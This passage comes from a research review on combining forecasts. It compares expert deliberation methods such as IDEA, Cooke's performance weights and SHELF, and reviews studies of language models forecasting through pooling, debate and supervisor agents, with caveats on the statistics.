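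Participants in IDEA also became more confident, giving narrower intervals around their best guesses. More active participants did not have significantly narrower intervals, so Hanea and colleagues speculate that the confidence came from seeing other people's intervals rather than from the discussion. The students in Zurich also became more confident after seeing only other people's numbers. An organiser could test this explanation by having some experts exchange reasons without seeing one another's estimates.

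*Investigate Discuss Estimate Aggregate for structured expert judgement* (Hanea, McBride and colleagues, 2017) compared IDEA directly with an equal-weight linear pool and a prediction market, and found that it performed well against both. Some of the differences were not statistically significant, and the study may have been too small to detect important effects.

After a discussion, the choice of fixed rule seems to make only a modest difference. *Mathematically aggregating experts' predictions of possible futures* (Hanea, Wilkinson and colleagues, 2021) compared many rules on three datasets, two of them from IDEA. Some rules gave more weight to people who offered better reasons, knew more about the subject or were more willing to change their minds. Most of the rules tested had very similar accuracy and calibration, although the majority did better than the simple average or the median.

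### Polarization

The tournaments provide little sign that discussion commonly drives forecasters to harmful extremes, but it can do so in groups whose members start out on the same side. *What Happened on Deliberation Day?* (2007), by David Schkade, Cass Sunstein and Reid Hastie, describes an experiment in two Colorado cities, liberal Boulder and conservative Colorado Springs. Residents discussed climate change, affirmative action and civil unions for same-sex couples with people from their own city. Afterwards, the Boulder residents were more liberal and the Colorado Springs residents more conservative, even in the views they gave privately. Opinions within each group had also become more alike.

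The questions were about policies, so no outcome could show which group had moved in the wrong direction. But the two cities moved apart on the same questions, so at least part of the change must have come from the different selections of arguments the groups heard. An organiser can reduce this risk by choosing experts who disagree at the start. The Colorado experiment deliberately put like-minded people together, so it is weak evidence about how such a panel would behave.

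### Weights from past performance

A linear pool that weights experts by past performance, as in Roger Cooke's Classical Model, is a harder fixed rule for discussion to beat. In a common version, experts give their 5th, 50th and 95th percentiles for the answer to each test question. If an expert is well calibrated, the truth should fall below the 5th percentile 5% of the time, between the 5th and the 50th 45% of the time, between the 50th and the 95th another 45%, and above the 95th the remaining 5%.

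The calibration score is roughly the probability that an expert whose percentiles are right would do at least as badly by chance. With ten questions, it falls steeply as more answers land outside the expert's 90% range. These figures assume that the answers fall symmetrically around the median:

| Answers outside the 90% range | Calibration score |
|---|---|
| 2 of 10 | 0.83 |
| 4 of 10 | 0.10 |
| 6 of 10 | 0.002 |
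| 8 of 10 | 0.000005 |

An expert's weight is their calibration score multiplied by a measure of how informative, or narrow, their distributions are. Experts whose calibration score is below a cutoff get no weight. Cooke (2022), in *Supplementary Information for Structured Expert Judgment*, explains that informativeness usually varies by less than a factor of three within a panel, while calibration can vary by several orders of magnitude. Differences in weight therefore come mostly from calibration. Of two equally informative experts, the one with four misses gets more than fifty times the weight of the one with six.

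That is a large difference to base on ten questions. Cooke accepts that ten can reveal only large differences between experts, but argues that such differences are common. To test this, he took the panels in 58 studies and randomly reassigned their answers among the experts 1,000 times. If the differences between experts were just luck, a real panel's average calibration should have ranked, on average, at about the 50th percentile of its shuffled versions. The actual average was about the 76th percentile.

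Professional experts differ persistently in how well they judge their own uncertainty, whereas Becker and colleagues' participants showed almost no consistency from one kind of question to another. The two findings are compatible. Guessing the number of sweets in a jar may require different knowledge from guessing the calories in a meal, while overconfidence may affect an expert's answers to every question in a technical field.

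### The dispute over performance weights

Cooke reports that performance weights gave better calibration than equal weights in 45 of the 58 studies, and a better product of calibration and informativeness in 53. However, these comparisons used the same questions to set and test the weights, which favours performance weights. The calibration scores also show a smaller advantage than the count of 45 suggests. Each method scored below 0.05, the conventional threshold for judging the stated percentiles wrong, in three studies.

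Informativeness improved more consistently. In 37 of the studies, performance weights at least doubled the information score. Cooke says doubling the score corresponds roughly to halving the distance between the 5th and 95th percentiles. A narrower range can be very valuable to someone planning flood defences, for example, as long as it remains reliable on questions that were not used to set the weights.

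Robert Clemen challenged the method on this point in 2008. He left out one test question at a time, set the weights from the others, and checked the combined distribution on the omitted question. He found that performance weights gave more informative but less well-calibrated distributions than equal weights, according to *A Comparison of Prior Elicitation Aggregation using the Classical Method and SHELF* (Williams, Wilson and Wilson, 2020). Clemen also thought the method probably needed more than ten test questions to work well.

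Cooke replied that leaving out one question at a time is unfair to performance weights. Suppose an expert misses four of ten questions, with two true values above their stated range and two below. When the omitted question is one of the four misses, the expert has three misses in the remaining nine and a calibration score of about 0.27. When it is one of the other six, the expert has four misses in nine and a score of about 0.06. The expert therefore gets the most weight on the questions they answered badly, which can't happen with equal weights.

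This objection to the test is sound, but it doesn't show that performance weights would have won a fairer one. Later studies divided the questions into larger groups, so that omitting a single answer had less effect on the weights. According to Hanea and colleagues, Abigail Colson and Cooke found in 2017 that performance weights beat equal weights in 54 of 73 professional studies when tested on questions that had not been used to set the weights. Cooke reports that, in a more recent analysis, the difference between the methods is extremely unlikely to be due to chance.

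The evidence now favours performance weights for quantities when good test questions are available. It is weaker for the probabilities of single events. Hanea and colleagues (2021) explain that event probabilities require many more test questions, because a single outcome gives little information about whether 0.7 was a good forecast. In the IDEA tournament, performance weights improved the best group's score only slightly, and the improvement was not statistically significant.

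### Equal weights, Cooke's method and SHELF in a clinical trial

Williams and colleagues compared both kinds of weights with SHELF, in which experts discuss their private judgments and agree on one distribution. Three specialists who were helping to plan a trial of a new diagnostic test for motor neurone disease answered ten test questions individually and then again as a group. Williams and colleagues set Cooke's weights for each question using the specialists' answers to the other nine.

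They used three scores. The first was the squared distance between the median and the true answer, which they call a Brier score even though it doesn't measure a probability. The other two also depend on how much probability the distribution placed near the truth:

| | Squared error (lower is better) | Logarithmic score (lower is better) | Quadratic score (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best single expert | 24.7 | 40.2 | 0.29 |
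| Equal weights | 26.6 | 37.3 | 0.51 |
| Cooke's method | 14.7 | 36.3 | 0.50 |
| SHELF | 18.8 | 34.9 | 0.64 |

SHELF was best on two of the three scores and Cooke's method on the other. Williams and colleagues concluded that there was some evidence for SHELF, and they recommend it when the experts have time to meet. But one group of three people answering ten questions can't establish a general ranking. Williams and colleagues also tested the methods by leaving out one question at a time. Cooke had criticised this kind of test, and it may understate how well his method performed.

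The meeting also gave the specialists an explanation of certain quantities in the trial, which some had not clearly understood when they made their individual judgments online without a facilitator. They said the explanation was useful. If they had received it before giving their first estimates, both weighted averages might have been better too.

The study also shows a practical weakness of averaging distributions. One quantity was the new test's chance of detecting the disease in patients whom the standard test would identify only six months later. The equal-weight pool gave high probability to values near 0.8 and near 1, but low probability to values near 0.9. This accurately reflected the specialists' disagreement, but Williams and colleagues could see no medical reason why 0.9 should be less plausible than the values on either side. The distributions the specialists agreed on were easier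 to interpret and usually narrower. For the quantities in the trial itself, nobody yet knew whether the narrower distributions reflected knowledge or overconfidence.

### Sharing information without having to agree

The best evidence that interaction helps comes from studies in which each person gave their own final answer. The Good Judgment Project's forecasters shared information and then reported individual probabilities, and Becker and colleagues' participants saw other people's estimates before privately revising their own. Both studies had suitable comparison groups. Their results support letting people exchange information and then averaging their revised forecasts, as IDEA does.

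The evidence for requiring agreement is less clear. Rohrbaugh's groups, Navajas and colleagues' groups of five and the three specialists using SHELF all did well after reaching a joint answer. But in each case the main comparison was with estimates made before the discussion, so the discussion alone may explain the benefit. A specialist who realises in a meeting that they misunderstood a question can correct their private estimate without agreeing with anyone. To find out whether agreement itself helped, Williams and colleagues would have needed a second private estimate from each specialist after the discussion but before the group settled on its answer.

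Requiring agreement could still help by making people resolve a misunderstanding they would otherwise ignore, but it could also hide a disagreement that further discussion would not resolve. The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which the Forecasting Research Institute ran in 2022, produced a disagreement of this kind. Over several months, 169 people forecast threats to humanity up to 2100. About half were experts, mostly on particular risks, and the rest were superforecasters, people with excellent records in earlier tournaments. They made individual forecasts, debated them in teams and had financial incentives to write persuasive explanations.

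Few participants changed their minds much. At the end, the median expert gave human extinction by 2100 a probability of 6%, and the median superforecaster gave it 1%. For extinction caused by artificial intelligence, the medians were 3% and 0.38%. When the institute scored the tournament's short-term questions in 2025, it found no significant difference in accuracy between the two groups, so neither had a strong reason to defer to the other based on their records.

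A government that needs one number for the risk of extinction could average the two groups' medians and get 3.5%, or average their log odds and get 2.5%. It could also have told the participants to keep talking until they agreed. They might have settled on a similar figure, but after months of argument the figure would probably have reflected their patience more than any new evidence. Readers would also not have known that one group thought the risk was six times as high as the other did.

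## Language models as forecasters: pooling compared with deliberation

Experiments with people rarely isolate the effect of discussion, partly because nobody can make forecasters forget a discussion and answer the same question again. Language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, allow a cleaner test because researchers can run the same model on hundreds of questions, with and without other forecasters' arguments, and control every new document it receives. They can also give every copy of a model the same documents or divide the documents among the copies.

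A model tested on past events may repeat an outcome that was in its training data. Companies also train their models on much of the same text, so different models tend to make the same mistakes.

### Reading each other's forecasts

Schneider and Schramm (2025), in *The Wisdom of Deliberating AI Crowds*, tested language models on 202 yes-or-no questions from a 2025 tournament on the forecasting site Metaculus. One was whether new American unemployment claims would exceed 220,000 in a particular week. Three models forecast each question separately. Each then received the other two models' forecasts and reasoning, and gave a second forecast.

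The models were GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, whose training data all ended before the questions appeared. Some groups had one of each, and others had three copies of the same model. The experiment also varied the background information, giving the three members either the same three packages of facts or a different package each.

Schneider and Schramm measured accuracy by log loss, also called the log score. Lower scores are better, and a forecast of 0.5 always scores 0.69.

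| Group | Information | Log loss before | Log loss after | Change | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Different models | Shared | 0.501 | 0.481 | −0.020 | 0.017 |
| Different models | Distributed | 0.475 | 0.453 | −0.022 | 0.18 |
| Copies of one model | Shared | 0.525 | 0.545 | +0.020 | 0.14 |
| Copies of one model | Distributed | 0.517 | 0.525 | +0.008 | 0.72 |

Deliberation produced a statistically significant gain only for different models with shared information. The gain was small, equivalent to raising the probability assigned to the actual outcome from about 0.606 to 0.618. Schneider and Schramm made four comparisons without adjusting for the number of tests. The simplest adjustment would require a p-value below 0.0125, and none of the four comparisons met that threshold.

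Different models with distributed information gained about as much, but their results varied more from question to question. In that condition, the study could reliably detect only changes of about 0.047 or more. The two p-values therefore don't show that deliberation works better when everyone has the same information.

The study also couldn't test whether models benefit from pooling their information, because the information didn't seem to help. Forecasts made before deliberation were not significantly better with the extra facts. The gain may instead have come from seeing how a different model reasoned. A second attempt alone is less likely to explain it, since the copies also got one and did slightly worse.

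In every condition, the group's forecast was the median of its members' forecasts, both before and after deliberation. The experiment therefore compared a fixed rule alone with deliberation followed by the same rule. No group had to agree on a number, so the results don't show whether requiring agreement would have helped. A better fixed rule, applied to the first forecasts, might also have matched the gain from deliberation. Newer models have since replaced all three, and they may benefit more or less from deliberation.

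### Dividing the evidence

Li, Tao and colleagues (2026), in *Diverse Evidence, Better Forecasts*, gave each forecaster different evidence. Their procedure, InfoDelphi, uses three copies of GPT-5.4 mini as agents. For each question, the researchers collected up to 20 documents from before the outcome was known. The procedure gives all three agents the most relevant half and deals out the rest in turn, so each agent starts with about two thirds of the documents.

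The agents make private forecasts and then exchange arguments, which must cite documents. Once an agent has cited a document, the others can read it too. The agents never see each other's probabilities, so they can't simply move towards the majority's number. Each then makes a second forecast, and the procedure averages these three forecasts.

The last step, shrinkage, moves the average towards 0.30. It halves the distance if the average is above 0.30 and reduces it by a fifth if the average is below. An average of 0.7 becomes 0.5, and 0.1 becomes 0.14. Li and colleagues added this step because the agents overestimated the probability of events. Shrinkage breaks unanimity preservation, since the joint forecast is 0.5 when all three agents forecast 0.7.

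One question was whether the singer Sabrina Carpenter would say the word "nervous" during a television appearance. Two agents gave probabilities of 0.68 and 0.72, largely because she had used the word in a recent interview. The third gave 0.22, arguing that a particular word is unlikely to come up in a short appearance. Pooling these forecasts by their median would have given 0.68. After exchanging arguments, the agents gave 0.28, 0.24 and 0.23, and Carpenter didn't say the word.

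Deliberation can also strengthen a shared mistake. Asked whether the American football player Jaelan Phillips would change teams before a deadline, the agents first gave probabilities of 0.18, 0.18 and 0.27. None of their documents mentioned a possible trade. After deliberating, they lowered their forecasts to 0.12, 0.14 and 0.14, but the trade went ahead.

InfoDelphi had a Brier score 13% better than the best of nine other methods on 250 questions from the prediction market Polymarket, and 18% better on 231 questions from the FutureX benchmark. The best alternative on both sets was an ordinary debate, in which three agents read all the documents and saw each other's probabilities and reasons.

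These percentages overstate the benefit of deliberation. Li and colleagues chose the shrinkage values using the 250 Polymarket questions, although they applied them unchanged to FutureX. When they gave the ordinary debate the same shrinkage, its Brier score improved from 0.182 to 0.165 on Polymarket and from 0.243 to 0.206 on FutureX. InfoDelphi scored 0.158 on Polymarket and 0.201 on FutureX, and neither remaining difference was statistically significant.

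The alternatives were also weak. Always forecasting the overall frequency of yes answers would have scored 0.178 on Polymarket and 0.229 on FutureX. Without shrinkage, none of the nine methods beat this baseline, but InfoDelphi did.

Li and colleagues also removed parts of the procedure one at a time, again on the Polymarket questions:

| Version | Brier score before shrinkage | After shrinkage |
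|---|---|---|
| Full InfoDelphi | 0.1647 | 0.1575 |
| Random choice of shared documents | 0.1665 | 0.1586 |
| Agents exchange probabilities, not arguments | 0.1687 | 0.1585 |
| No exchange at all | 0.1698 | 0.1596 |
| All agents read everything (ordinary debate) | 0.1815 | 0.1650 |

The only change that made the score significantly worse was giving every agent all the documents. Without any exchange between agents, the procedure is a linear pool of three independent forecasts. Before shrinkage, this pool still had about 70% of InfoDelphi's advantage over the ordinary debate.

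Another test complicates the conclusion that dividing the evidence was what mattered. When all the agents read all the evidence and exchanged arguments but not probabilities, they scored 0.1649 on Polymarket, almost exactly the same as the full procedure with divided evidence. On FutureX, however, hiding the probabilities barely helped, and the groups with divided evidence did significantly better.

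### Why a debate may go nowhere

In the ordinary debates, one exchange removed about three quarters of the agents' disagreement and left their errors almost perfectly correlated. *Debate or Vote* (Choi, Zhu and Li, 2025) gives a mathematical model of why such debates may not improve accuracy.

Suppose five agents answer a question that has two possible answers. Each has an urn containing three balls for the right answer and two for the wrong one. An agent answers by drawing a ball and putting it back, so it has a 0.6 chance of being right. It then adds a matching ball for each of the five answers, including its own. If four were right, seven of the ten balls in the urn are now for the right answer, and the agent's chance of being right next time is 0.7. If only two were right, the chance falls to 0.5. On average three are right, which leaves the chance at 0.6.

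A quantity whose expected next value always equals its present value is called a martingale. Choi and colleagues prove that each agent's probability of the right answer is one under three assumptions:

- Its beliefs behave like the urn, which represents what statisticians call a Dirichlet distribution.
- It gives every answer it hears the same weight, whatever the reasons behind it.
- The agents it hears, including itself, have the same average belief as it does.

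Identical agents with identical inputs who all hear each other satisfy the third assumption.

In this example, debate makes a majority vote less accurate. Before any exchange, the majority of five independent agents is right 68.3% of the time. After one round, the agents' urns have the same contents, so their errors are correlated, and the majority is right 66.7% of the time.

The second assumption leaves out the exchange of evidence that people usually hope for in a debate. Someone who learns relevant evidence and updates by Bayes' rule should, on average, become more confident in the right answer. The agents in the model don't, because they only count answers. The theorem therefore doesn't rule out a benefit from arguments like the one about the television appearance.

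Choi and colleagues compared debates with majority votes on seven sets of questions, mostly in subjects such as mathematics, medicine and logic. With five copies of the small model Qwen2.5-7B, the vote was right 77% of the time on average and the best form of debate 74%. With Llama 3.1-8B, the figures were 72% and 70%. Qwen's whole advantage from voting came from the two sets on arithmetic and school mathematics. On the other five, the best form of debate did as well or slightly better. None of the questions were forecasts, so the results are weak evidence about how the methods compare at estimating probabilities of future events.

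Later work changes the assumptions. *Demystifying Multi-Agent Debate* (2026) shows that the chance of a right answer tends to rise if agents give more weight to confident answers and those answers are more likely to be right. *Learning from Self-Debate* (2026) achieves a similar rise by training models to criticise answers better. Results also differ between models. In *When Debate Helps* (2026), debate improved little on voting for Qwen2.5-3B but did consistently better than voting for the newer Qwen3-4B. *Efficient Multi-Agent Reasoning via Confidence-Guided Adaptive Debate* (2026) contrasts the martingale result with a 2025 theorem by Hu and colleagues that gives conditions under which debate beats a majority vote.

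### Learning how to combine forecasts

A median or a simple average is easy for deliberation to beat. If the models have answered many earlier questions, an analyst can use those results to learn a better pooling rule.

Peng, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Two Heads Are Better Than One*, asked whether two weaker models could together match a stronger one. They used existing forecasts by 70 models, from GPT-3.5 Turbo to GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, and sorted the models into 16 overlapping groups, each made up of models that had answered the same questions. They learned the weights on half of the questions and tested them on the other half. At least one pair of weaker models matched or beat the group's best model in 11 of the 16 groups with learned weights, and in 8 with a simple average.

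However, each group had about 70 such pairs on average, and Peng and colleagues picked the best one using the test results. Only 315 of the 1,121 pairs, or 28%, matched or beat the best model, and an analyst wouldn't have known in advance which ones would. A more dependable result is that the learned combination was at least as good as both of its own members for 96% of the pairs. Using more than two models added little. The number of successful groups rose to 12 with three models and was 11 again with four or five.

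Peng and colleagues call their rule linear pooling, but its weights don't have to add up to 1. In one case, Claude 3.5 Sonnet got a weight of 0.42 and GPT-4.1 a weight of 0.25. If both gave an event a probability of 0.6, the combined forecast would be only 0.40. The result also depends on the question's wording. If the question were whether the event would *not* happen, both models should give a probability of 0.4, and the same weights would produce 0.27, which implies a probability of 0.73 for the event.

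The rule therefore doesn't preserve unanimity, and its probabilities for an event and its complement need not even add up to 1. But it can correct models that are biased towards yes. Peng and colleagues report that correcting the models individually can't generally explain the gains, so combining them also contributes.

Douven (2026), in *Wisdom of LLM Crowds*, used 15 models, ranging from Mistral 7B to GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, without access to web search. The main test used 94 questions from the prediction market Manifold whose outcomes became known only after all the models' training data ended:

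| Rule | Brier score |
|---|---|
| Median | 0.343 |
| Simple average | 0.313 |
| Neural network | 0.264 |
| Logistic regression | 0.241 |

Logistic regression multiplies each model's forecast by a learned weight, adds the results and converts the total into a probability. It did much better than the simple average, but always answering 0.5 would have scored 0.25, so the learned rule mostly turned a very bad forecast into a barely useful one. Its advantage came from large gains on some questions, since it beat the average on only 46 of the 94.

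Nine of the 15 weights were negative, so the combined forecast fell when those models gave a higher probability. Clemen and Winkler's normal model can also give a negative weight to an expert whose errors are strongly correlated with a better expert's. Douven found that the size of a model's weight depended more on the independence of its errors than on its accuracy. With only 15 models, though, the correlation of 0.48 between weight and independence falls just short of the usual threshold for significance.

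Other studies suggest that models are rarely independent of one another. Kim and colleagues (2025), cited by Li and colleagues, found that when two models are both wrong, they often choose the same wrong answer. In a 2026 study by Matthew Aitchison and colleagues, cited by Peng and colleagues, the strongest models' forecasts were often highly correlated, so a somewhat weaker but more unusual model could add more to a pool.

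Douven's results also show how much models' memory of outcomes can distort a comparison. On a set of 208 questions that included older ones, the average of the five small models had a Brier score 36% worse than that of the ten larger ones. On the 94 newer questions, the difference was only 9%, and Claude Opus 4.6 fell from second place among the 15 models to ninth. An analyst who learned weights from the older questions might reward models for remembering the answers. Douven's learned rules had to be trained on such questions, which may have made the rules worse.

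### A supervisor that checks the facts

*AIA Forecaster* (Alur, Stadie and colleagues, 2025) describes a system, built at the investment firm Bridgewater, that falls between pooling and deliberation. Several agents each search the news and make a forecast without communicating with each other. A supervisor agent then reads all their reasoning, looks for disagreements, searches for facts that might settle them, and produces a single forecast.

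For example, if two agents' answers differ on whether a bill has passed a committee, the supervisor can look it up. Averaging would treat the two forecasts as equally well informed. The forecasts also stay independent, because each agent produces its own without access to the others' answers.

The search seems essential. When Alur and colleagues asked a model only to read the forecasts and merge them, the result was substantially less accurate than a plain average, because the model gave too much weight to unusual opinions. A plain average gives every forecast the same weight, however persuasive the argument for it. The supervisor improved on averaging only when its task was to resolve disagreements with new evidence.

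Li and colleagues included a version of this system among their nine alternatives. On the Polymarket questions it scored 0.190 without shrinkage, compared with 0.199 for the median of five independent agents. But every method in that experiment worked from a fixed set of documents, so the supervisor couldn't search for new information, and the comparison is weak evidence about the original design.

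Using its own searches, the AIA Forecaster matched human superforecasters on ForecastBench, a standard set of forecasting questions. It did slightly worse than market prices on a harder set of prediction-market questions, but its forecasts combined with those prices did better than the prices alone.

The last step in the AIA Forecaster is a statistical correction called Platt scaling, which multiplies the log odds of the forecast by one constant and adds another. Alur and colleagues use it to extremize forecasts because they found that models' forecasts are too close to 0.5, for instance 0.6 when 0.85 would be right. Li and colleagues found that InfoDelphi's forecasts on the Polymarket questions were too extreme, and the same kind of correction, fitted to those forecasts, lowered 0.8 to 0.57. Copying the correction from one system to the other would have made the forecasts worse, so each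 new system needs its own test questions.
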